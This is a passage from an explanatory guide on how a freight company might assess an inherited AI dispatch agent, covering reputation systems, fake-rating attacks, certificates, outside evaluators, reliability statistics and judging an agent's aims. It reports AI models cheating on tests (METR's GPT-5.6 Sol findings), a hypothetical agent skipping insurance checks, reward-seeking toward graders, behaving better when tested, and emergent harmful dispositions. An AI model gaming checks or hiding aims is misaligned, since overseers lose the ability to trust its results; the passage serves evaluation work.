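The equality test of Gao and colleagues is more sensitive to such changes. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more often than not, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The freight company could compress the official base model and compare the result with the inherited model. If it found no difference, the old firm had probably just compressed the model. A clear difference could mean that somebody had trained the model further, or only that the old firm had used a different compression method. The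 test would not show what any extra training was for, and it would probably miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

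## Relying on the word of others: reputation, audits and certificates

Other people may know how the dispatch agent treated people before the sale, which the freight company can't learn from tests on the weight file. A carrier that took bookings from the agent for two years could say whether it paid on time, and an auditor may once have examined it. When the company accepts such a statement, it is judging whoever vouches for the agent instead of judging the agent itself.

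Someone else's word about an agent helps only if they have good evidence, would lose something by being wrong, and are describing the same version of the agent doing the same task. The carrier has good evidence about its own payments but none about the loads that went to its competitors. The old firm had far more evidence, but it was trying to sell the business. A satisfied customer may be remembering an earlier version of the agent.

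### How reputation systems work

Reputation systems pool the experience of many strangers. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) describes the one eBay used at the time. After a sale, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and eBay showed each person's running total. A buyer who would never buy from the seller again could still affect the seller's future sales, so the seller had a reason to behave well.

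Many people didn't leave a rating, and some kept quiet about a bad sale because they feared a bad rating in return. Sellers could also form a group and praise each other. A total or an average doesn't show who gave the ratings or how much money was involved, so an agent could earn hundreds of good ratings by delivering $50 parcels and then steal a truckload of sofas.

Resnick and colleagues thought that reputation systems shouldn't work in theory, yet eBay's seemed to work reasonably well. This is only mildly encouraging for AI agents, because software can open accounts and write reviews much faster than a dishonest seller could in 2000.

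### Fake raters

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Suppose a dishonest agent has 10 ratings that average 80 out of 100, and carriers accept only agents with at least 90. Its owner can open new accounts and give it top marks. The number of fake ratings needed is

n × (target − current average) / (100 − target), rounded up,

where n is the number of existing ratings. Here that is 10 × 10 / 10, or 10 fake ratings. An agent with 1,000 ratings and the same average would need 1,000, so a long record makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

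If a reputation system accepts any number as a rating, a single fake rating can ruin an agent's average. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Using the median instead would help a good deal, since an attacker would have to control about half the ratings to set it at will.

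### Starting again under a new name

An owner whose agent has a bad reputation can also register it under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) uses game theory to work out how this harms everyone else.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, and in each round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

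When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, keep the 2 points and return as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

In a sturdier arrangement, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". A player who cheats and starts again under a new name then loses at least as much as the cheating gained. The average payoff per round is about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced each round. If that share is 10%, the average is about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. They prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably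 better.

The average loss is small, but honest newcomers bear most of it. An honest agent without a history has to accept worse terms because nobody can distinguish it from a cheat with a new name. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. The freight company could similarly ask an unknown agent's principal to pay in advance.

If everyone treated an updated agent as a complete stranger, its owner would have to earn trust again after every update and might put off security fixes. Only the agent's record of competence needs to restart, because its record of honesty reflects on the owner, who hasn't changed.

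Friedman and Resnick also found that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than making them hand over some value to established players. That result probably doesn't carry over to agents. The players in their model differ only in how they choose to behave, whereas an operator also needs to find out whether a new agent is competent, and can do so at little risk by giving it small jobs.

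They considered two ways to avoid the dues. One is an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will also keep out poorer honest players. The other is an issuer that gives each person only one pseudonym per market, so that carriers in one market could warn each other about a cheat without being able to follow an honest customer into other markets.

The issuer can sign a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare this to using an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter and seals it inside. The issuer checks the applicant's identity and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. For agents, the issuer would have to count the people or companies responsible for them rather than the agents themselves, since anyone can copy a program.

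### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared database that many computers maintain together). According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file with the agent's description and addresses.
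- The reputation registry lets any account except those of the agent's owner and operators rate the agent. The reviewer enters a number and can add tags and a link to evidence, such as a payment receipt.
- The validation registry lets an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work. The validator might repeat the job, after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports dishonestly.

The first two registries have been running since January 2026. The validation registry is intended for high-value work, but Singh reports that the developers withdrew it for rework, so it was not part of the official deployment in September.

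An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's side to authorise each reviewer. The deployed version does neither. Authorisation would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but it would also have let owners choose who reviewed their agents, and according to the draft, fake identities could still have inflated a reputation.

Xiong and colleagues collected the records from Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

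| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as fake or coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
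| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and most of the ratings provide no reliable information about anyone. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all the ratings, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Among agents with ratings on a 0 to 100 scale, the median agent needed one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

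The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. This method may flag some honest people, such as colleagues whose employer set up their accounts. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and tags, which looks much more like the behavior of software than of independent customers.

Nobody has shown that these ratings caused serious losses. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, so there was little to steal. Cheats would have more reason to buy ratings if agents handled more valuable work, such as large freight shipments.

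Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction behind each rating, limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. Payment receipts would offer limited protection, because a cheat can pay its own agent from a new account and keep the money. *AgentValve* (2026) describes another defence, which limits a group's influence to the trust that honest agents outside the group have placed in it, so adding fake members doesn't raise the limit. However, an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet would also have very little influence.

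Even honest ratings can mislead. Singh points out that an owner can sell an agent's token with its reputation attached. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying an agent's identity to its operator, software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A reader could then at least see what the ratings refer to.

### What a certificate covers

Auditors can look much more closely at an agent than customers can. Before relying on a certificate, an operator should find out what the auditor examined, what access the auditor had, how long the audit took and who paid for it.

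*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate for a single deployed agent, covering its model version, surrounding software, tools, permissions and owner. The certificate states which actions the agent may take, how independently and under what conditions it may act, and what controls contain it. It has an expiry date and lists changes, such as a new model or wider permissions, that void it sooner or require new tests. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no certificate, however good its average performance.

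The proposal has three levels of assurance. For an "asserted" profile, the organisation using the agent compiles its own evidence. For a "validated" profile, the organisation also tests the agent in its own environment. Only a "verified" profile requires an independent assessor to run the tests, so an operator should check the level before relying on a profile.

A certificate for the dispatch agent might cover bookings under $5,000 with approved carriers, and payments that a person approves one by one. It would no longer apply if the company later let the agent make payments by itself, or if staff were approving all payments without reviewing them. It is sensible to check the logs for signs of such unreviewed approvals.

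The proposal was still a working draft in September 2026, and it is not yet clear whether agents with these certificates fail less often. Frequent updates could also make the certificates expensive to maintain.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders also examine the companies that develop the most advanced models. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in August 2024 that both companies would give the government institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2026 the companies also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who can observe training and talk to staff as well as test a model.

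Anthropic announced its most extensive arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

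Some outside evaluators have a narrower scope and less freedom to publish than others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A reader who sees only that "an outside evaluator reviewed the model" can't tell whether the review had such limits.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further problem. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore seems to fall short of that standard. A group of evaluators has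 published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and the scheme is voluntary. OpenAI has said it will also let third parties evaluate its models, but according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Criticizing a developer may therefore hurt an evaluator more than making a mistake would. METR's right to publish without approval reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, since a developer can still choose not to invite an evaluator back.

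Even an excellent report from METR would be of little use to the freight company. Its dispatch agent runs from a weight file on the company's own machine, and Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so the agent doesn't use any of the models METR is examining. A company whose agent did use Claude would learn something about Anthropic's safety practices, but not whether its own agent chose carriers fairly.

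### Insurance and bonds

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so its price can be evidence of the risk. Suppose an insurer offers to cover the dispatch agent's misdirected payments, up to $50,000 a year, for a premium of $1,500. If it keeps a third for costs and profit, it expects to pay out about $1,000 a year, the same as it would expect from a 2% chance of losing the full $50,000.

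However, the company may learn less than this from the price. An insurer that charges the same for every dispatch agent has not priced the risk of this particular one. A policy may also be cheap because it excludes the most likely losses, such as those from errors after a model update. The company should ask what the insurer examined and which changes would end the cover, much as it would with a certificate.

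A bond is a deposit that the agent's principal loses if the agent misbehaves. Suppose the furniture retailer's supposed agent comes with a $20,000 bond, and a thief would have a 50% chance of forfeiting it. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the thief would still profit from stealing $30,000 worth of sofas. To deter that theft, the bond would have to exceed $60,000.

Honest principals get a bond back, so it costs them less than an entry fee of the same size, though they still need the cash to post it. But Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody has to decide when a principal has forfeited the bond, and everyone must trust that judge. A bond that covers honest mistakes as well as theft is more informative, because an owner who expects many mistakes won't want to post one.

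### Who should keep the records

Private platforms have a reason to keep reputations to themselves. Resnick and colleagues report that Amazon let users import their eBay ratings until eBay objected that the ratings were its property. A public registry would let an honest agent's owner take its history from one market to another, and let a carrier warn strangers.

The objection to a registry is that whoever runs it gains power over everyone who needs to be listed. Friedman and Resnick accepted that an issuer of one-per-person pseudonyms would need a monopoly, unless competing issuers shared their lists. They suggested auctioning the role and auditing the winner. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that a single registry would force every agent to use one method of finding others.

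Scores can also distort behaviour. An owner who can buy a rating for less than a cent has little reason to earn one. Even honest owners might concentrate on what reviewers notice. For example, a carrier will notice how fast the dispatch agent pays but can't see whether the agent gave the best loads to a friend of the former owner.

These objections are stronger against official scores than against public records. A public record could list who is responsible for an agent, which credentials issuers have revoked and which paid jobs ended in a dispute. Such a list would be useful, and its keeper would have less discretion than someone who calculates a score. ERC-8004's designers left out an official score, partly because they feared monopoly and gaming. They expected others to build systems for judging the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these had yet to emerge. Anyone who reads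 the registry must therefore sort the evidence themselves or rely on a private company's score, and relying on such scores brings back some of the concentration the designers wanted to avoid.

For the freight company, a registry would be most useful as a way to find the agent's earlier customers and ask them directly.

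## Estimating reliability from a short track record

If the dispatch agent's earlier customers confirm that its 400 bookings went well, the freight company can calculate how high the agent's failure rate might still be. The calculation is simple, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents.

### An upper bound from a clean record

If an agent has probability p of getting each booking wrong, and one booking's outcome doesn't affect the next, its chance of getting n bookings in a row right is (1 − p)^n. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have a 1.8% chance of getting through 400 bookings without a failure, so the dispatch agent probably fails less than 1% of the time.

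To find an upper bound, the company looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n bookings without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 400 bookings without a failure, the bound is about 0.75%.

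| Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A bound ten times lower takes roughly ten times as many clean runs. A failure also raises the number of runs needed. If one booking goes wrong, the company needs 473 bookings rather than 299 to support a bound of 1%.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To claim that, the company has to start with some view of which failure rates are plausible.

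### A best estimate

Such a view is a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before anyone looks at the record. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the record to produce the posterior, the updated probabilities. The company should do this calculation rather than rely on its managers' impressions, since people tend to revise their estimates too little when they see new evidence.

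The simplest version is the Beta-binomial update. It describes the prior as if the company had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, then adds the real ones:

average failure rate = (a + failures) / (a + b + runs)

With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). After 400 bookings without a failure, the average estimated failure rate is 1/402, or about 0.25%.

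This is a third of the earlier figure because it is an average, whereas 0.75% is a limit that the failure rate probably doesn't exceed. The two methods give nearly the same limit. With a uniform prior, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.74%. If the company makes 2,000 bookings a year, it should expect about 5 failures and plan for as many as 15.

The posterior also gives an 80% chance that the next 100 bookings will all succeed and about a 50% chance that the next 400 will.

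A uniform prior is odd for a dispatch agent, though, because it treats a failure rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%. The company might know that similar agents fail about 2% of the time. If it gives that knowledge the weight of 100 bookings (a = 2, b = 98), the expected failure rate after 400 clean bookings is 0.4%. The choice of prior matters because there are so few failures in the record.

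### When the prior is incomplete

A complete prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can honestly do. Zhao and colleagues argue that people who pick one for mathematical convenience add assumptions they can't justify, and that this is dangerous when the record contains few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%." Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

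Say the company has tried the agent on some old orders and is 70% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. It wants to know how confident it can be, after 400 clean bookings, that the rate is below 1%. The worst prior puts the 70% at a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest that the company's statement allows. It puts the other 30% just above 1%, where an unacceptable agent would have the best chance of producing a clean record. The company's confidence is then

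θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

where θ is the initial confidence (70%), ε is the target (0.1%) and b is the bound (1%). This comes to 98.9%. If the company had started with only 10% confidence in the target, it would have reached 81%.

The worst prior describes what a sceptic could believe without contradicting anything the company has said. This makes it useful if the company has to justify its decision to an insurer or a court, even if nobody holds that belief.

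### When more clean runs lower confidence

The calculations so far assume that bookings are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens if the assessor isn't quite sure of that. In their model, a failure can make another failure on the next run more likely or less likely. Software can fail in clusters, for example because similar difficult cases arrive together or because one error corrupts its memory.

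The table applies their method to the freight company's figures. In the last column, the company gives a 5% probability that failures cluster.

| Clean bookings | Worst-case confidence if bookings are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 85% | 82% |
| 400 | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 66% |

If the company has even a little doubt, its confidence peaks at around 400 bookings and then falls. After 2,000 bookings without a failure, the company is less confident than when it started.

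An agent whose failures are highly clustered can have a long clean record without being reliable. For example, an agent might handle every booking correctly if carriers send prices in one format and get every booking wrong if they use another. If there is a 1% chance that carriers use the wrong format, and the format never changes, the agent has a 99% chance of a clean record of any length. An agent that fails independently on 0.1% of bookings has only a 14% chance of completing 2,000 without a failure. As a clean record grows, the clustered agent becomes a better explanation for it than the independent one.

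Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If the assessor instead sees a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound rises to 10%, about 2,100 times as high.

Sometimes testing is no use from the start. If the freight company's doubt about clustering were 30%, the same as its doubt about the 0.1% target, its worst-case confidence would start falling almost immediately and reach 61% after 400 clean bookings. If a few isolated failures occur, and the assessor initially thought clustering at least as likely as meeting the target, worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how many clean tests follow.

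Confidence doesn't decline in this way if the software might be perfect. A short program that refuses any payment over $5,000 might have no faults, and a perfect program will always produce a clean record. It would be hard to argue that an agent based on a language model might be perfect.

Oddly, a few failures can help, because even one among thousands of successes shows that the system neither always succeeds nor always fails. If the assessor began with enough confidence that the system meets the target, worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, though this takes many more runs.

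These are worst cases, and a manager could reasonably feel better about the agent after 2,000 clean bookings. But they show that at some point the company should stop counting bookings and look for a different kind of evidence. Salako and Zhao mention that a record can also be clean because the tests were too easy or because nobody noticed the failures. The company could test the agent on unusual orders and check a sample of old bookings against the carriers' invoices. It would probably learn more from either than from another thousand routine bookings.

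### Predicting the next bookings and sorting the failures

An operator may care less about an agent's failure rate than about whether it will get through the next week without failing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that the next runs will all succeed, given past successes and failures and a partial prior. If the freight company is initially 70% confident that its agent meets the 0.1% target, and bookings are independent, the worst-case probability that the next 100 will all succeed is about 88%.

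The worst prior for this prediction puts the remaining 30% at a failure rate of about 0.35%, rather than just above 1%. An agent with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would be unlikely to fail in the next 100 bookings. Salako and Muhammad emphasise that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. An operator therefore can't use a single pessimistic prior for every claim.

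In a later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study records that don't say what kind of failure occurred. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can make a supposedly cautious estimate far too optimistic. In one case, an assessor who took account of the type of failure needed about a thousand times as many further failure-free runs to regain the lost confidence as one who didn't.

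With weaker prior knowledge, no number of clean runs was enough. If an assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, a sceptic can treat a single miss as proof that this monitor isn't good.

The freight company can easily avoid this problem by recording what went wrong each time, instead of writing "error" both for a truck that arrives at the wrong hour and for a payment sent twice.

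### What breaks the calculation for agents

The bound of 0.75% applies if all 400 bookings came from the current version of the agent, resembled future bookings, were independent and would have shown up as failures if they had gone wrong, but the company doesn't know whether any of these conditions holds.

The old firm may have changed the agent at some point. If only the last 60 bookings came from the present version, they support a bound of 4.9% on its failure rate. The earlier bookings are still evidence, and Zhao and colleagues show how to use them if the assessor can state how the old and new failure rates are likely to be related. For example, the company might be 90% confident that an update made the agent no worse. It needs a reason for that confidence, because updates can make language models worse at some tasks while improving them at others.

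The work may also change. Suppose 380 of the bookings were domestic and 20 crossed a border. The company can put a 95% upper bound of 0.8% on the domestic failure rate, but only 14% on the cross-border rate. The record contains no separate evidence about customs forms or a new kind of cargo. An agent that recognised a test might also behave better during it than afterwards, and counting successes wouldn't reveal this.

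Many of the bookings may have been nearly identical. If the 400 consisted of 40 standing orders that the agent repeated ten times each, they could provide little more evidence than 40 independent bookings, and 40 runs without a failure only support an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. A company that runs its own tests has the same problem, since it may be tempted to rerun a convenient set of old orders and count every run.

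The log may be missing some failures. If the old firm noticed only half of the agent's mistakes, the bound doubles to 1.5%, and if it noticed one in ten, the bound is 7.5%. An overpriced booking is particularly easy to miss, because the truck arrives and nobody complains.

An agent that rarely fails on single steps can still fail often on long tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error (0.99^50). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.98% of steps right, or make one mistake in 5,000. These figures assume that steps are independent and that any mistake spoils the result. Agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, but an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step. It is therefore better to measure the agent's success rate on whole tasks of the length it will actually do.

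### Running the same task again

An inherited log usually records each job once, so an operator can't tell from it whether the agent would succeed again on the same job. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't accept a good average as proof of reliability. They divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

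| Dimension | What it covers | What the freight company might check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Whether the same order succeeds every time |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Whether "book" and "arrange" lead to equally good results |
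| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Whether bookings it calls certain are in fact correct |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Whether it pays the right amount |

To calculate outcome consistency, an evaluator runs each task several times and finds the share of runs that succeed, p̂. The task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An early preprint misstated this calculation.

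A task also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, because the measure is designed to ignore ability. Two agents that both complete 80% of their runs on 20 orders can therefore get different scores. An agent that always succeeds on 16 orders and always fails on the other four scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five on every order scores 0.36. A dispatcher can find out which orders the first agent fails and handle them personally, but the second agent might fail on any order.

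Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, with randomness in word choice set to zero where the provider allowed it.

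Over 24 months of releases, the models became much better at completing tasks but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on general ones. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. This would matter to a freight company if its agent sometimes paid a carrier before confirming the booking.

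The detailed results are more mixed than the headline finding. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, and they broke fewer rules. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the customer service tasks, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong, so the freight company has particular reason to test payments.

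Part of the gap between ability and consistency comes from the consistency formula. A model that improves from one success in five to three in five is much more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 0.36 to 0.04. The overall score also leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately because an average could hide rare disasters. The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of surrounding software. It is good evidence that an operator shouldn't infer consistency from ability, but it can't be used to predict how consistent a particular dispatch agent will be.

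The company can check how consistent the agent is by running it on old orders in a copy of the company's systems where no real bookings or payments go through. Running 20 varied orders five times each would give a useful first look, but the 100 runs would not count as 100 independent bookings because they repeat the same 20 orders.

### Stating the conditions

A failure rate means little unless the reader knows the test conditions. The Agent Reliability Profile, a certificate that Hsu and colleagues propose for agents in finance, reports those conditions with the result. The agent's autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls together determine which tests it must pass. For example, an agent that asks a person for help must be tested on how well that handover works, while one that acts alone must be tested on whether it can stop safely.

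Hsu and colleagues recommend repeated runs and most of the same measures as Rabanser and colleagues, but they don't combine the results into one score. The organisation sets the minimum acceptable result for each measure before testing begins. The tests must include routine and difficult work, cases at the edge of the agent's job, tool failures, contradictory instructions and attempts to make it do something forbidden. A record lists the untested conditions, and each result comes with a statement of how closely the test resembled real use.

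By these standards, the dispatch agent's log is evidence about routine bookings and little else. Even if the company doesn't adopt the whole scheme, one page stating which version handled which kinds of bookings, and what would count as a failure, would prevent most of the mistakes described above.

### What counts as a success

Even with a good set of tests, the result depends on how the tester scores them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR reports a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

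METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, cheating means breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, and METR normally counts it as failure. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

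Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the test had few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. R&D World reports that the estimate without the cheating attempts was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

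The three figures come from the same model and the same attempts. METR's usual rule is the sensible one for most operators, because people who delegate a task normally want it done within the rules. The high figure may still matter to someone who wants to know what the model could achieve if it broke the rules.

The freight company could face the same choice. Suppose it discovers that in 8 of the 400 bookings, the agent got past a check on the carrier's insurance by entering an old certificate number. All eight trucks arrived. If the company counts these bookings as successes, the upper bound on the failure rate stays at 0.75%. If it leaves them out, the bound is 0.76%, which looks reassuring only because the company has discarded evidence of a problem. If it counts them as failures, the observed failure rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.6%.

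The company should write down its scoring rule before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to choose the rule that makes the agent look best. For a dispatch agent, a booking that skips the insurance check should count as a failure even if the delivery goes well, because the check exists for the rare truck that crashes.

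## Judging an agent's intentions from its behaviour

The freight company can count skipped insurance checks as failures to learn how often the dispatch agent breaks its rules, but it can't tell from that count whether the agent favours somebody, such as a carrier that belongs to a friend of the former owner, when the rules leave it a choice.

### Intentions without minds

An agent's intention here means a stable tendency to steer towards some outcome. Knowing this tendency helps predict what the agent will do in new situations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such tendencies a model's disposition. Examples include accepting shutdown and passing up chances to gain more access.

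The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) why it can make sense to attribute goals to a machine. One can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate the currents in its chips and probably hasn't read its code, but she can predict that it will capture a queen she leaves undefended. Dennett also argued that having beliefs amounts to being predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree, but an operator can predict an agent's behaviour this way without settling whether it really has beliefs.

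An agent can do something repeatedly without aiming to do it. The dispatch agent might often book the friend's carrier because it is using an old price list, in which case correcting the list will end the pattern. But suppose the carrier raises its prices and the agent starts citing the carrier's punctuality instead, then holds loads back when the carrier's trucks are busy. Assuming that the agent aims to give this carrier work would then predict its behaviour better than assuming any single fault.

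The agent's aims can also differ from those of its maker and its principal. The old firm may have wanted cheap freight while one of its engineers wanted to help a friend. Kaplan cites a model that developed a tendency nobody intended. Researchers trained it only to write insecure code, but it then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity.

Conversely, an agent may faithfully serve a principal whose interests conflict with the operator's. If the furniture retailer's agent bargains hard over delivery prices, it is doing its job. Testing an agent gives evidence about its own tendencies. To judge what its maker or principal wants, the company has to look at contracts, instructions and who stands to profit.

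### Why good conduct leaves aims open

Agents with different aims often act the same way. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example from training, in which a program called a grader scores a model's work. A model that pursues a high score from the grader and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

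To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its users or developers, researchers train it on invented documents that make it believe the grader rewards something users or developers don't want. They then measure whose preference the model follows.

Close monitoring makes it harder to judge an agent's intentions from its behaviour. If someone checks every payment, even an agent that would steal when unwatched has a reason to pay correctly. Limiting an agent's power has a similar effect. An agent that can spend only $200 at a time would gain little by cheating and could lose its chance at larger sums, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with $200,000.

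The company can learn more from cases where a biased agent and a fair one would act differently. For most of the 400 bookings, the friend's carrier may have been either the obvious choice or clearly unsuitable, so both agents would have done the same. But suppose that in 30 cases the carrier cost slightly more than an equally good rival. If the agent chose the rival every time, it probably wasn't favouring the friend.

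The agent could still have another hidden aim, since no finite record of its behaviour can rule out every possible one. The company should concentrate on aims that somebody had a reason to give the agent, or that training is known to produce.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test can reveal about an agent's aims. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent has a hidden harmful aim. It runs a test that well-meaning agents pass 99% of the time and ill-meaning agents pass 90% of the time. If the agent passes, the company should lower its estimate only slightly, to about 4.6%.

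Out of 10,000 such agents, 500 would be ill-meaning and 9,500 well-meaning. About 450 of the ill-meaning agents and 9,405 of the well-meaning ones would pass. Ill-meaning agents would therefore make up 450 of the 9,855 that passed, so a pass lowers the probability that an agent is ill-meaning only from 5% to 4.6%. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pass is for the two kinds of agent, is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass gave no information about an agent's intentions.

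| Chance that an ill-meaning agent passes | Chance of a harmful aim after a pass | Chance of a harmful aim after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 60% | 3.1% | 68% |
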